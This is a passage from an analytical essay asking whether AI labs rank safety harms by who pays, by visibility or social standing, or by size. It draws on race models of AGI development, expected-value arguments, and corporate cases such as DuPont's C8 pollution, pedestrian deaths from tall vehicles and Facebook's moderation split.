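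Responding to one visible victim is easier to defend in a lab than in a donor. A gift to Rokia helps only Rokia, whereas a safeguard that a lab builds after one user's death protects every later user in the same danger, who can number in the thousands. The bias would then lie between kinds of harm, with a death getting more attention than a gradual loss of skill among a million users because the death has an identifiable victim and a date.

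### Who stands for humanity

Some harms are visible and well measured and still don't count as safety problems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) explain this using the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that modern Western thought treated one kind of person, the white, middle-class and supposedly rational man, as if he were the human being in general. She called this figure "Man" and the substitution his "overrepresentation". Defining Black and Indigenous people as less than human helped Europeans justify slavery and colonial rule. On this account, the definition of a human being also determines whose well-being is taken to represent everyone's.

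Silva and Oduro argue that the definition of AI safety works in the same way. The leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If a model reaches a stated level of danger in one of these areas, its developer must act. Most frameworks have no such trigger for a model that puts Black people at a systematic disadvantage in housing, employment or criminal justice. The first kind of harm is called catastrophe and the second is called bias, and Silva and Oduro conclude that this distinction depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They note two exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

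The best example for this view is harm caused by safety measures themselves. Several research teams found that toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English, but presented the findings as ethics research. It is hard to argue that harm to a product's users is unrelated to safety when a safety measure causes it.

One reply is that extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Someone who valued every person equally could agree with both, so putting extinction first does not prove that a person cares only about Man. But the reply depends on how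 likely extinction is, and it does not justify ranking a cyberattack on a company above a medical algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care. Safety frameworks include such cyberattacks without claiming that they would end humanity.

A lab could also answer that other staff handle discrimination under another heading, so its absence from "safety" only reflects how the lab organizes its work. This is a fair reply if the fairness staff can delay a release on the same terms as the staff who test for dangerous capabilities. If they can only advise, the heading matters a great deal, because it determines whether concern about a harm can delay a release.

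Silva and Oduro support their argument by classifying conference papers, and they stated in advance which results would contradict it. They concede that the separation they found between safety and race research is "partly true by construction", because their definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked the papers' vocabulary and place of publication, which do not depend on those definitions. But only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If fear of the catastrophes that threaten Man set the research agenda, as their theory holds, there should be far more. A simpler explanation is that researchers choose problems they can measure on a model without studying people. That habit would also exclude most evidence of racial harm, whatever the researchers thought about race. The count of 28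 is not conclusive, because it omits preprints and industry reports, where a lot of work on catastrophes appears.

### Intellectual roots and closed networks

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after she wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the definition back further. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) come from the eugenics movement. Eugenicists sought to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

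In Silva and Oduro's summary, the argument is that these schools inherited the eugenicists' idea that intelligence ranks people. The schools promise a paradise built by superior minds and warn of an apocalypse if the project goes wrong. Because they count only species-wide losses, they never treat harm to one group as catastrophic. Their followers still build the technology despite fearing an apocalypse, because that fear gives them a reason to build it first.

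The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and that is no reason to reject correlation. Whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system, not on who first worried about it. A community's history can still explain why it finds some dangers easier to imagine than others, which suggests where to look for dangers it has overlooked. Showing that it has overlooked them requires separate evidence.

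Grouping seven schools under one name also hides disagreements among them. Effective altruists, for example, have directed large sums to preventing malaria among some of the world's poorest people, which counts against the claim that they overlook such people. Globaia cautions in a guide to the paper that not everyone associated with these schools holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection.

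Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, offer an explanation that does not involve eugenics. According to Silva and Oduro's account of the work, safety researchers form a lively but insular community that developed mostly outside universities. Its members share a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, and they have their own terminology, reading and overlapping sources of funding. Ahmed and colleagues point out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. If the people who set a lab's priorities, review its research and fund the outside groups all know one another, a harm that none of them has encountered can be left out of those priorities without anyone deciding to exclude it.

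Most young research fields have few funders and their own jargon, so insularity alone is weak evidence of bias. An insular community would overlook any harm outside its experience, including losses among well-off retirees. Under Wynter's argument, by contrast, a community that takes Man as its standard would notice the retirees before it noticed poor Black tenants. Insularity is the more hopeful explanation because a lab could test it by hiring people from outside its network and checking whether its list of harms changed.

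### Telling the explanations apart

The three views differ most clearly in their predictions about visible victims who can't sue and paying customers with little social standing. The predictions below assume that the harms are equally large and cost the same to prevent.

| Who is harmed | If payment decides | If attention decides | If standing decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named bystander with no legal claim, whose story is widely covered | Only as much action as the likely loss of sales justifies | Strong action | Depends on who the bystander is |
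| Paying users from a marginalized group, with no coverage | The same as for other customers who are as likely to leave or sue | Little action | Little action |
| A business customer with a contract, in a private dispute | Strong action | Little action | Strong action |
| Well-off retirees whose savings go to an untraceable voice-cloning scam | Little action | Little action until one victim becomes known | More action than for poor victims of the same scam |

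A researcher could test the attention view by using the disaster study's design to compare similar AI incidents that became public in busy and quiet news weeks. If labs did more about the incidents from quiet weeks, news coverage would explain the difference. To tell whether the labs acted out of sympathy or fear of losing sales, the researcher would again need an advance estimate of the sales at risk.

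Marginalized customers are harder to study than the table suggests. A group with little money brings in little revenue, and a language with few speakers may be expensive to cover, so a lab could neglect both for purely commercial reasons. Speakers of African American English make a better comparison because they can pay the same subscription as their neighbors, under the same contract and laws. But if they seldom complain because they expect no one to listen, the lab loses less by ignoring them, and the payment view again explains the neglect. The test therefore needs to compare groups of customers who cancel or complain at the same rate.

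Separating the effect of social standing from that of attention requires comparing harms that are equally serious and equally covered. Suppose two groups of users suffer equally serious failures that get equal time on the evening news. If the lab gives one failure a threshold that can block future releases and answers the other with an apology and a fairness workshop, attention can't explain the difference. The standing view would be hard to defend if labs began to let discrimination block a release without a lawsuit or scandal forcing them to.

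## The view that priorities should follow the size of the harm

Many people who work on AI safety would reject both of these explanations. They would say they put engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI first because these would do by far the most harm, regardless of who might sue or make the news. They rank harms by multiplying the probability of each by its size. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and no present harm from AI comes near that.

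On this view, catastrophe is not a concern only for the privileged. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would probably kill a larger share of the poor than of the rich. The victims of extinction would be the most dispersed group possible, since they would include everyone alive and, on some moral views, everyone who would have lived later. They fit the definition of a dispersed group in an odd way, because each would lose everything but nobody would be left to trace the loss or claim compensation for it.

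### The arithmetic of catastrophe

The argument does not depend on counting future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

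Shulman and Thornley then consider a $400 billion program that lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI. The estimate of a tenth of a point is based on judgment.

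Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does a similar calculation for AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. How much to spend also depends on how well spending works. In Jones's model the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

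s/(1 − s) = η·δ·v.

Here δ is the probability of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life (about 180 times their yearly consumption), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If δ is 1 percent and η is only 0.01, the formula gives about 1.8 percent of national income. With Jones's preferred assumptions, the result is 15.8 percent, and the average over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions is 8.1 percent. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

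### Why labs would still spend too little

A lab can't lose more than it owns, so the payment view already implies that labs spend too little on preventing catastrophe. Models of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) explain why labs may not be careful enough to prevent extinction, even though it would also kill their owners and staff.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety makes "doom" less likely but delays the firm's arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

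The model also has a critical market size, above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that size because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make doom less likely, because they have more to spend on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely in a market with only a few labs.

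Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In a simplified version, suppose that disaster has probability q and causes each of two labs a loss of D, whichever of them deploys AGI first. If there is no disaster, the first lab gains V and the other gets nothing. The first lab can expect (1 − q)V − qD and the second −qD, so being first is worth (1 − q)V more. D cancels out of this difference, so making the disaster ten times as bad would not deter either lab. This assumes that a lab can't make disaster less likely by waiting.

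*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab's own speed adds to the danger, so each lab has some reason to slow down. But with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is an input to the model rather than a result. A common limit on research, set to maximize the labs' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. That limit still accounts only for what the labs themselves stand to lose.

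The two models differ on what one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's main case, when one lab almost stops its research, the others only reduce the share of their computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three labs stopped.

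More safety work doesn't remove the problem either. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. A lab can therefore emphasize catastrophe above every other harm and still do too little to prevent it.

All three models assume that labs know the risk. Shulman and Thornley point out that if labs disagree about it, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, adds that people neglect rare catastrophes because they can recall no recent example and because very large numbers of victims leave them numb. So the attention view also implies that labs would do too little about catastrophe.

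### Whether bystanders get too much attention

Some opponents of broad AI liability believe that safety advocates talk far too much about harm to third parties. They think truly uninvolved victims are fairly rary, and that advocates focus on them because of an existing interest in extreme risks. Businesses and their insurers want to know who pays when an AI product fails at its ordinary work, and contracts can settle that. Contracts can also protect some outsiders. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic model unless the lab meets an accuracy standard, which benefits patients even though they signed nothing.

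Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) gives this position some support. It argues that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, because market forces and safety regulations often make companies careful anyway. However, market forces do little to protect bystanders.

Contracts also depend on liability law. The hospital is willing to pay for a more accurate model partly because its patients could sue it. In the voice-cloning scam, only the scammers have a contract with the lab. Its terms may forbid fraud, but the victims can't enforce them. Unless the lab is liable, the victims bear the loss by default, even if the lab could have prevented it more cheaply than they could.

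The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related scams in one year, which suggests that such victims are not very rare, though the complaints don't show how many of the scammers used a leading lab's model. The opponents themselves accept that contracts can't deal with catastrophes.

### Leaving some harms to others

A lab might also not work on a harm because someone else is better placed to prevent it. An employer that screens job applicants with a model knows who applied and whom it hired, and is already bound by discrimination law. An environmental agency can measure what a data center's generators emit and fine the operator. But neither can find out whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen unless the lab gives them access. If everyone did the work they were best placed to do, a lab's safety team would spend little on discrimination even if it cared about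 discrimination as much as about pandemics.

Leaving a harm to another body is a good defense only where that body can act on it. An employer sees its own applicants, but it can't see that the same model is turning away the same kinds of people at a thousand other companies. The lab could test for that once, on everyone's behalf. For pollution, the defense is weaker when the lab chooses the site and the power supply. A lab dividing the work in good faith would give the other bodies the information they need, such as test results for different dialects or figures on energy use. If it withheld this information, it would be hard to believe that it had left the problem to someone better placed.

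### Disputed odds and cheap fixes

Ranking harms by expected size requires probabilities, and estimates for AI vary widely. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Another group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures are answers to somewhat different questions, but the choice among them greatly affects Gan's result. When Gan replaces 75 percent with 25 percent, the benefit of a common limit falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

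Ord got his 10 percent by multiplying an even chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 percent chance of disaster if it arrived. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is nearly certain by then would have to double the estimate. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative they use, and they note that researchers' answers in one survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

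Experts also disagree about what a catastrophe would look like. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent's greatest fear was that people would dismiss the risk as impossible, while another worried more about corporations using AI unethically. A third thought it was a mistake to expect catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating damage to society. If the third respondent is right, some of the dispersed harms that labs treat as minor are part of the catastrophe.

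Even if we knew that one risk was high, cheap fixes for other harms would still be worth funding. On the accident curve used earlier, the first dollar spent against a $20 million harm saves two dollars, so it is worth spending about $700,000 to prevent that harm, however large the other dangers are. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes the cost-benefit test, not just those against the largest risk.

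A lab that is short of researchers can't take on every project that passes a cost-benefit test, but it would rank projects by the harm each prevents per dollar, not by the size of the harm. Correcting a filter that misreads African American English might rank quite high. Returns also diminish as spending on preventing catastrophe grows. In Jones's model, doubling the extinction risk raises the best level of spending by only about half. If labs leave cheap and effective fixes undone, something other than the size of the harms must explain it.

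### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. For this reason, *Nature*'s editors urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

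One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

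The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely. One result did suggest distraction, as people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, the largest, found no such drop.

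These results count against the claim that members of the public can only worry about one kind of harm at a time. They are much weaker evidence about labs, because a reader can worry about a second danger without neglecting the first, but a researcher who spends a week on pathogens can't spend the same week on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A lab's budgets would be better evidence than a survey, and they would support the critics if spending on present harms fell whenever spending on catastrophe rose.

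### Where the three views part

Three questions would help show whether labs set safety priorities according to payment, visibility or standing, or the size of the harm.

- **Do companies generally neglect people who cannot make them pay?** If companies in other industries protect bystanders as well as they protect customers, the payment view loses much of its support. If they neglect bystanders even where the bystanders' losses are larger and as cheap to prevent, companies are not following size.
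- **Does the range of harms that labs cover fit size, payment or standing?** A heavy stress on catastrophe fits both size and standing, so it can't separate them. A better test would compare disasters that would mainly kill poor people with equally likely and equally deadly ones that would mainly kill the rich. A lab that follows size would treat these alike and would also make cheap fixes for smaller harms, whoever suffers them. A lab that follows payment would make only the fixes that save it money.
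- **Do labs act for visible victims or because of legal exposure?** A news story that threatens neither lawsuits nor sales tests the attention view, and a new law or court ruling tests the payment view. A lab that follows size would respond to either only if it learned that the harm was larger, likelier or easier to prevent than it had thought.

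## Whom safety spending protects in other industries

Companies' treatment of bystanders is easier to study in manufacturing than in AI. American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987, and courts have more than once changed who must pay to clean up polluted land. Researchers can use those rulings to test the view that companies prevent the harms they must pay for, because the rulings didn't change how harmful the pollution is.

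### When a court changes who pays

Large companies often run their plants through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies that they own. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent usually doesn't have to pay its debts. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the United States made an exception for the cost of cleaning up toxic sites. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, and others if it could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ended this exception in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that, a parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The ruling changed little in the rest of the country, where courts already followed a narrow rule.

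Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. They followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, about half of them in the regions where parents gained protection. They mainly compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent.

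Akey and Appel found no change in production or employment, so busier factories are unlikely to explain the increase in pollution. The plants did become about 15 percent less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution. A local economic boom can't easily explain the increase either, because plants in the same regions that had no parent company did not pollute more. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling.

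The size of the effect is much less certain than these checks suggest. About 85 percent of the observations show no ground releases. Akey and Appel added one to each figure so they could take its logarithm, and results from this method can depend on the units of measurement. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalyzed 46 papers that rely on such methods and found that 14 to 37 percent of the key estimates gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes.

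Poisson regression, a common alternative, needs no added constant. Applied to the simplest version of Akey and Appel's comparison, it gives a fall in pollution of about 5 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. This doesn't refute the original finding. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that Poisson regression can be far from the best choice for data with many zeros and uneven variation. But Akey and Appel's study alone does not firmly establish the ruling's effect on pollution.

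A later ruling moved costs in the opposite direction. In 2008 a federal court ordered Apex Oil to clean up a site it had polluted before its bankruptcy in the 1980s. Companies had often been able to shed such duties in bankruptcy, which left taxpayers with the bill and lenders with more money. In *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that after the ruling, lenders charged more to companies that were close to bankruptcy and released a lot of the chemicals the ruling covered. Those companies then did more to prevent pollution and released less of these chemicals.

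The ruling came weeks before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, which could have reduced pollution by reducing production. However, releases of chemicals the ruling did not cover did not fall. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Levine, 2022), an earlier summary of the same project, also reports no sign that companies had cut production. The law professor Michael Ohlrogge studied companies that operated only in the region where the ruling was binding. Their toxic releases fell by 12 to 30 percent, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*.

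Ohlrogge also studied water pollution by about 350 companies that went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive pollution rose by 50 percent, and serious violations rose by 80 percent. The judgment-proof model predicts this rise because the owners had little left to lose, but the companies may also have run out of money for maintenance. Pollution fell again once they filed for bankruptcy, which fits both explanations because filing gives lenders more control and can free up cash.

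Together, these studies make it likely that companies respond to who pays. But they measure pollution rather than how many people it hurts, so they can't show how much weight a company gives its neighbors' health. The best evidence on that is a single case in which a company's own documents became public.

### DuPont and its neighbors

From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s it knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. In 1984 it learned that C8 had reached the tap water of nearby towns. Senior managers met and considered giving up C8 or incinerating the waste, but decided to continue as before. DuPont went on to more than double production.

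Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used documents from later lawsuits to work out what each option was worth at the time.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the neighbors' health | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal payments that DuPont eventually made | about $100 million |

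The estimate of harm is deliberately low, covering only six diseases among 70,000 people and no environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator would have cost society about a twentieth of the harm it could have prevented.

For DuPont the calculation was different. It eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring, more than half of it in 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, these payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. The incinerator would have saved DuPont money only if the chance of being caught was above 19 percent. If the whole $1.1 billion had been due immediately, a 2 percent chance would have been enough.

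Shapira and Zingales think that the managers would have put the chance well below 19 percent, because DuPont's defeat depended on several strokes of luck. A family connection brought the first plaintiffs, whose cattle had died, to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had discussed C8 frankly in emails, not realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The plaintiffs then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to the six diseases. If each event had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

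That argument estimates the chance of only one route to court. DuPont might have been caught in some other way, so its true chance of being caught was higher. The 19 percent threshold is also rough, because it assumes that an incinerator would have prevented every later payment and leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. The $18.8 million is the cost of running the incinerator forever. If DuPont had shut it down when it stopped using C8 in 2013, the cost would be about $15 million and the threshold about 15 percent. Polluting was probably the profitable choice, but nobody knows what odds the managers had in mind.

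If DuPont's managers had known the full harm, they could have justified the incinerator by valuing their neighbors' health at just over 5 cents on the dollar. But the $369 million estimate of that harm depends on research that finished in 2012. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure to C8 was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out key findings and that people inside DuPont called C8 the company's "number one legal issue". That phrase shows they feared lawsuits, but they may not have expected thousands of people to fall ill.

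When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company can therefore underestimate a harm because it doesn't expect to pay for it, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

DuPont did more to protect its employees. In 1981, after a study found birth defects in rats, it moved female workers away from C8. It also monitored seven pregnant workers, two of whom had babies with eye or nostril defects. It set strict exposure limits for its staff, and the managers at the 1984 meeting heard assurances that staff exposure was below those limits. They heard no such assurances about the towns, and DuPont did not warn the residents. Workers probably had heavier exposure, which may explain part of the difference. But workers also knew where and by whom they had been exposed, while the neighbors had never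 heard of C8.

A single case doesn't establish how common this is, and Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender. There is some evidence that other chemical companies also failed to report risks promptly. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that reported risks late, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

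### Why poor people live near polluters

Unlike DuPont's neighbors, who lacked information, other communities know about the pollution but lack the power to stop it. In the United States, poor and minority residents are more likely than others to live near polluters. This pattern alone doesn't prove that companies care less about them, though people often take it as proof. *Environmental Justice* (Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins, 2019), a review of the economic research, explains why it doesn't.

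Companies may put plants in poor neighborhoods, either out of prejudice or because land there is cheap and close to railroads and highways. A neighborhood may also become poorer after a plant opens, as rents fall, residents who can afford to leave do so, and poorer people replace them. In that case the company didn't choose to put the plant near poor people, although it may still care too little about whoever lives there. Companies may also pollute more, and regulators may allow it, where residents are least able to resist. Researchers can separate the first two explanations by checking who lived in an area before the plant arrived. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how much each explanation contributes.

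*Testing for Environmental Racism* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether expected resistance from residents affected where hazardous waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. Areas where they planned to expand were 25 percent nonwhite on average, compared with 18 percent for other areas with such facilities. The best explanation was how likely residents were to organize against an expansion, which Hamilton measured by voter turnout. Protests and hearings make a site more expensive, so companies avoided places where they expected opposition.

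This result connects the payment and standing views. A company with no prejudice would still put more waste near people with little political power, because harming them costs it less. Race could also matter, because if a history of exclusion has kept turnout low among Black residents, an analysis that adjusts for turnout hides part of the effect of race. Hamilton also studied the expansion of existing facilities, which is weak evidence about why they are located where they are.

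### People inside and outside a car

Carmakers have a commercial reason to protect the people inside a car, because those people or their families choose which car to buy, while pedestrians have no say. Most drivers also walk, so differences in wealth or race explain less of the gap in protection here than they do near a waste site.

Features that protect a car's occupants can endanger other people. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) found that, in crashes between two vehicles, being hit by one that was 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 47 percent. In 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, analyzed nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes. Vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with low, sloping fronts. *The effect of front-end vehicle height on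 pedestrian death risk* (Tyndall, 2024) found that an extra 10 centimeters of front-end height raised a pedestrian's risk of death by 22 percent.

Crash ratings reinforced the difference. The US government designed its five-star ratings to tell buyers how well a car protects its occupants. Europe's main rating program has tested pedestrian protection since 1997, and European law has required new models to meet pedestrian standards since 2005. American regulators decided only in 2024 to add a pass-or-fail pedestrian test to their program. In the United States, carmakers therefore had a strong reason to compete on occupant safety and much less reason to design hoods that were safer for pedestrians.

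Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Vehicle design may have contributed, but so may faster traffic, distracted drivers and poorly lit roads. Tyndall's estimates of the total effect of design vary a lot. The 2021 paper concluded that about 1,100 pedestrians would have survived between 2000 and 2019 if the growth in SUVs had been in ordinary cars instead. The 2024 paper estimated that limiting front ends to 1.25 meters would save about 500 people a year. Buyers may also choose tall vehicles for their space or looks, in which case carmakers are following demand rather than trading pedestrians' lives for occupants'. Either way, pedestrians face the added danger, and neither the buyer nor the carmaker has to pay for it.

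### Facebook outside the United States

The closest case from the technology industry is how Facebook divided its work against misinformation. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to journalists. Based on those documents, *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Employees Flag Drug Cartels and Human Traffickers* (2021) reported that employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and labeling or removing false or misleading posts. Only 13 percent of those hours went to content from outside the United States, although about 90 percent of users lived in other countries.

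Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told *The New York Times* that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of whom were in other countries. The objection is reasonable, since the documents counted only part of the work. But it doesn't show that the total effort was in proportion to users or to harm, and Facebook did not publish figures that would show whether it was.

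Some reasons for an unequal split are defensible. Reviewing posts in a new language requires new staff and software, so an hour of work may prevent less harm in a less widely spoken language than in English. The 2020 election was also a reason to spend more in the United States. However, false posts can do at least as much damage in a country with ethnic violence and a weak press.

Revenue explains part of the pattern. The United States and Canada brought in a little under half of Facebook's revenue, far more than their share of users but far less than 87 percent. Pressure from American politicians and journalists probably explains some of the rest. The documents also showed that, outside the United States, Facebook spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", which keeps advertisements away from offensive posts, as on misinformation. Facebook could evidently find staff to review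 foreign content when advertisers, its paying customers, wanted it, so language alone can't explain why it did so little for users.

### Companies that did more than the law required

Some companies do protect people who can't make them pay. *Social License and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2004) studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States and found that mills often reduced pollution further than the law required. The main reason was pressure from neighbors and environmental groups, who could hurt a mill through bad publicity or by lobbying for stricter rules. So an estimate of φ, the company's share of a harm's cost, will be too low if it counts only legal duties. But a community too poor or disorganized to apply such pressure would get less protection, as in Hamilton's study.

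The payment view has more trouble explaining DuPont's promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The promise followed new scientific evidence of the damage and went further than an international treaty signed the year before, which required only that production be halved. The harm was spread across the world's population, and no skin cancer patient could have traced the illness to DuPont. But the company was also developing substitutes and could expect to sell more of them if CFCs disappeared. Four years earlier, it had decided not to spend $1 million a year on an incinerator in West Virginia. Profit explains both decisions more easily than concern for the public does.

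### What carries over to AI labs

The evidence from other industries supports the payment view more than the competing views, as long as political trouble and bad publicity count as costs. If DuPont had ranked harms by size, it would not have rejected the incinerator unless its managers badly underestimated the harm. Social standing clearly matters near waste sites, but at least partly because it affects how much residents can make a company pay.

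Delay should matter for AI labs too. A lab that expects to pay for a harm in 20 years, if at all, has little financial reason to prevent it now, especially if it is short of money. Labs also control much of the evidence about their own products, as DuPont did. They hold records of how people use their models and unpublished test results, and they can decide not to study a harm that might lead to lawsuits.

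Anyone with an account can test a released AI model for bias or dangerous advice, whereas residents of West Virginia could not test for C8 because they had never heard of it. Such testing helps much less with models that labs use only internally, or with untraceable harms such as voice-cloning scams.

The findings about where polluters put their plants apply to data centers, but the harms from a model don't depend on who lives nearby. Language may instead affect who is protected, because a lab can release a model worldwide after testing it mostly in English. Facebook's case suggests that the gap in protection would be widest where users bring in little money and their governments have little influence over an American company.

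The biggest difference is that AI safety work often protects several groups at once. An incinerator in West Virginia would have helped only DuPont's neighbors, and a lower hood mainly helps pedestrians. Training a model not to deceive people could protect both the customer who relies on it and a stranger whom someone might use it to cheat. Work that a lab does for its customers may therefore also benefit bystanders, even if the lab gives them no weight. Bystanders would still be exposed to harms that customers don't share or that customers cause on purpose.

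## What AI labs study, test, promise and warn investors about

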